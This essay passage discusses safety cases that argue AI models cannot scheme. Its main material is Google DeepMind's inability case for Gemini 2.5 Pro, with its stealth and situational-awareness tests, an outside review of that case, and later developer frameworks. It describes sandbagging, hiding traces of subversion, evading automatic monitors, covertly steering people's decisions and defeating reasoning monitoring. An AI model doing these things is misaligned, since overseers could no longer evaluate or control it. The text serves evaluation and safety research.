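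The 2024 template treats sandbagging as hypothetical and describes the models of that time as very unlikely to be capable of it, a judgement that later experiments have made outdated. Dassanayake and colleagues take the problem more seriously because deceiving an evaluator about one's ability to manipulate is itself manipulation, so a highly manipulative model might be especially good at passing the test dishonestly. They recommend testing the model in varied settings, adding noise to its weights and putting it in situations where consistent underperformance would have bad consequences, but they caution that these checks do not give complete assurance. The case for adding noise has since weakened, because it had almost no effect on password-locked models in later tests.

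The 2024 template also treats each supported claim as certain, a weakness its authors point out. They suggest that developers could attach a probability to each claim and carry these through the argument, which would show how quickly doubts add up. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

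In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, when the model is used inside the company. The main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

The argument had two parts. A misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. According to the company's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Writing H for severe harm, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness, the argument was

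H requires both S and A
The model lacks S or lacks A
Therefore the model cannot cause H

An argument of this form still holds if only one set of tests is wrong. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 20% chance of having missed an ability the model had. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is 4%. But sandbagging or poor elicitation would affect both sets at once, and could raise that chance to nearly 20%.

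Google DeepMind used five tests of stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then hide the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. Others covered strategic rule-breaking and secretly steering a person's decision. The pass mark for stealth was human performance on the same tasks, although the company acknowledged that it had tested very few people and that their results were noisy. The company also used eleven tests of situational awareness, with a pass rate that it called "somewhat arbitrary". Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the hardest stealth tests and did not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness tested.

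### An outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review by six people that took about four person-months. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison behind Bayes' rule. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

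| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

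The evidence supports the statements about test results better than the statements about what the model lacks. The reviewers thought only the tests of hiding traces and evading a monitor gave meaningful support for the claim about stealth. A model could fail the rule-breaking test because it planned badly. The test of steering decisions, if anything, counted slightly against the claim, because models swayed people between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

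For situational awareness, nine of the eleven tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. If a model failed eleven independent tests, the upper bound on the share of similar tests it could pass would be 24%, but if it failed only three, the bound would be 63%. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over time. And in real use, a model may not have to discover anything, because an employee may put the relevant details in the prompt.

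The case contained no proof that the model had not been sandbagging, and the reviewers found that Google DeepMind had not applied any technique to rule it out. A model with no awareness of its situation would have little reason to sandbag, but relying on that here would be circular, because the model's lack of awareness was one of the things the tests were supposed to establish. The tests recorded what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that failed to notice an opportunity from one that noticed it and did nothing. Training the model on a correct demonstration of each task, as in the auditing game, would have made its failures more convincing evidence of inability.

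The reviewers also questioned whether a model needs great stealth to cause severe harm. They cite two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. (The second falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which for financial losses starts at $1 billion.)

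Neither accident involved concealment, so both are good counterexamples to Google DeepMind's main claim as worded, which covered any severe harm from a misaligned model. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because a scheming model would have to get a harmful change past people who might look for one, and that probably takes some stealth. But if ordinary checks miss careless mistakes, the model may need much less stealth than the most skilled human has.

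Google DeepMind had anticipated many of the objections. In its paper, the company listed sandbagging, poor elicitation and noisy human results among the possible weaknesses, but argued that the case would hold for the near future anyway. It also clarified the main claim before the review began and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers' remaining complaint is that it did not estimate the size of these risks or explain why they were acceptable.

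That complaint depends partly on what the case was for. The reviewers judged it as support for a decision to deploy a model, but could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it that way or had meant it as exploratory research. They also say that developers in other industries typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the formula above, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. No list of hacking or persuasion tasks could be nearly that long, so a developer who wanted that level of confidence would need other kinds of evidence too.

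The case was supposed to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months. The reviewers object that it had no measurable condition for ending sooner. The case relied on the models lacking the ability to plan, understand people and find their way around computer systems, but the company would be trying to improve those abilities during that time because customers want them.

### What developers claim now

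Google DeepMind still makes a general inability argument in its framework of April 2026. If an assessment finds that a model is below all of the company's capability levels, the company treats the risk as acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when its abilities mean the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. The company therefore has to show inability, since doubt counts against the model. Stealth here means getting around basic oversight, which sounds like a much lower bar than the "top human-level" stealth of the 2025 case. But the framework has no numerical pass mark for stealth, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, criticises the company's reliance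 on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

An inability claim has no fixed expiry date, but it lapses when the company judges that the model has changed enough. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities or improvements that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A change in how other people use the same model, such as better software for running it, might not trigger a new assessment, although the company tries to allow for such software in its tests.

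Once a model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness, the company no longer relies on a claim of inability. Instead, it periodically assesses the risk, considering the model's tendencies, its abilities and the safeguards around it. It can then accept the risk if, for example, the model seems very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. This requires evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

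Inability is becoming harder to claim for Google's newer models. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary on that model's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. The model was also much more likely than earlier ones to recognise a test, though it is unclear how much this affected the results. When it had a motive, it could often defeat attempts to monitor its written reasoning, but doing so made it worse at hard tasks. The 2025 argument about stealth would be difficult to repeat for a model like this one.

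In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) made the more limited claim that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks. A developer can defend such a claim without showing that the model cannot deceive at all. Anthropic based it on tests of sabotage, deliberate underperformance in research and strategies for subversion, but said it did not have high confidence in its elicitation of these abilities. It therefore also argued that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and that monitoring provided some protection.

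In April 2025, OpenAI decided to stop assessing its models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people, and to monitor for manipulation afterwards, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Without an assessment before release, there is no pass mark for persuasion and no basis for claiming that a new model lacks it. Monitoring can reveal that people are using a model to manipulate others, but an absence of reports would show little about what the model could do.

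Companies that build products on these models have even less information to work with. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical robotics firm that wants to use an AI model to write code for its machines. The firm would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own safety case, but AI developers do not currently provide one. The firm would have to choose its own pass mark and run its own tests, probably with less access to the model than the developer has.
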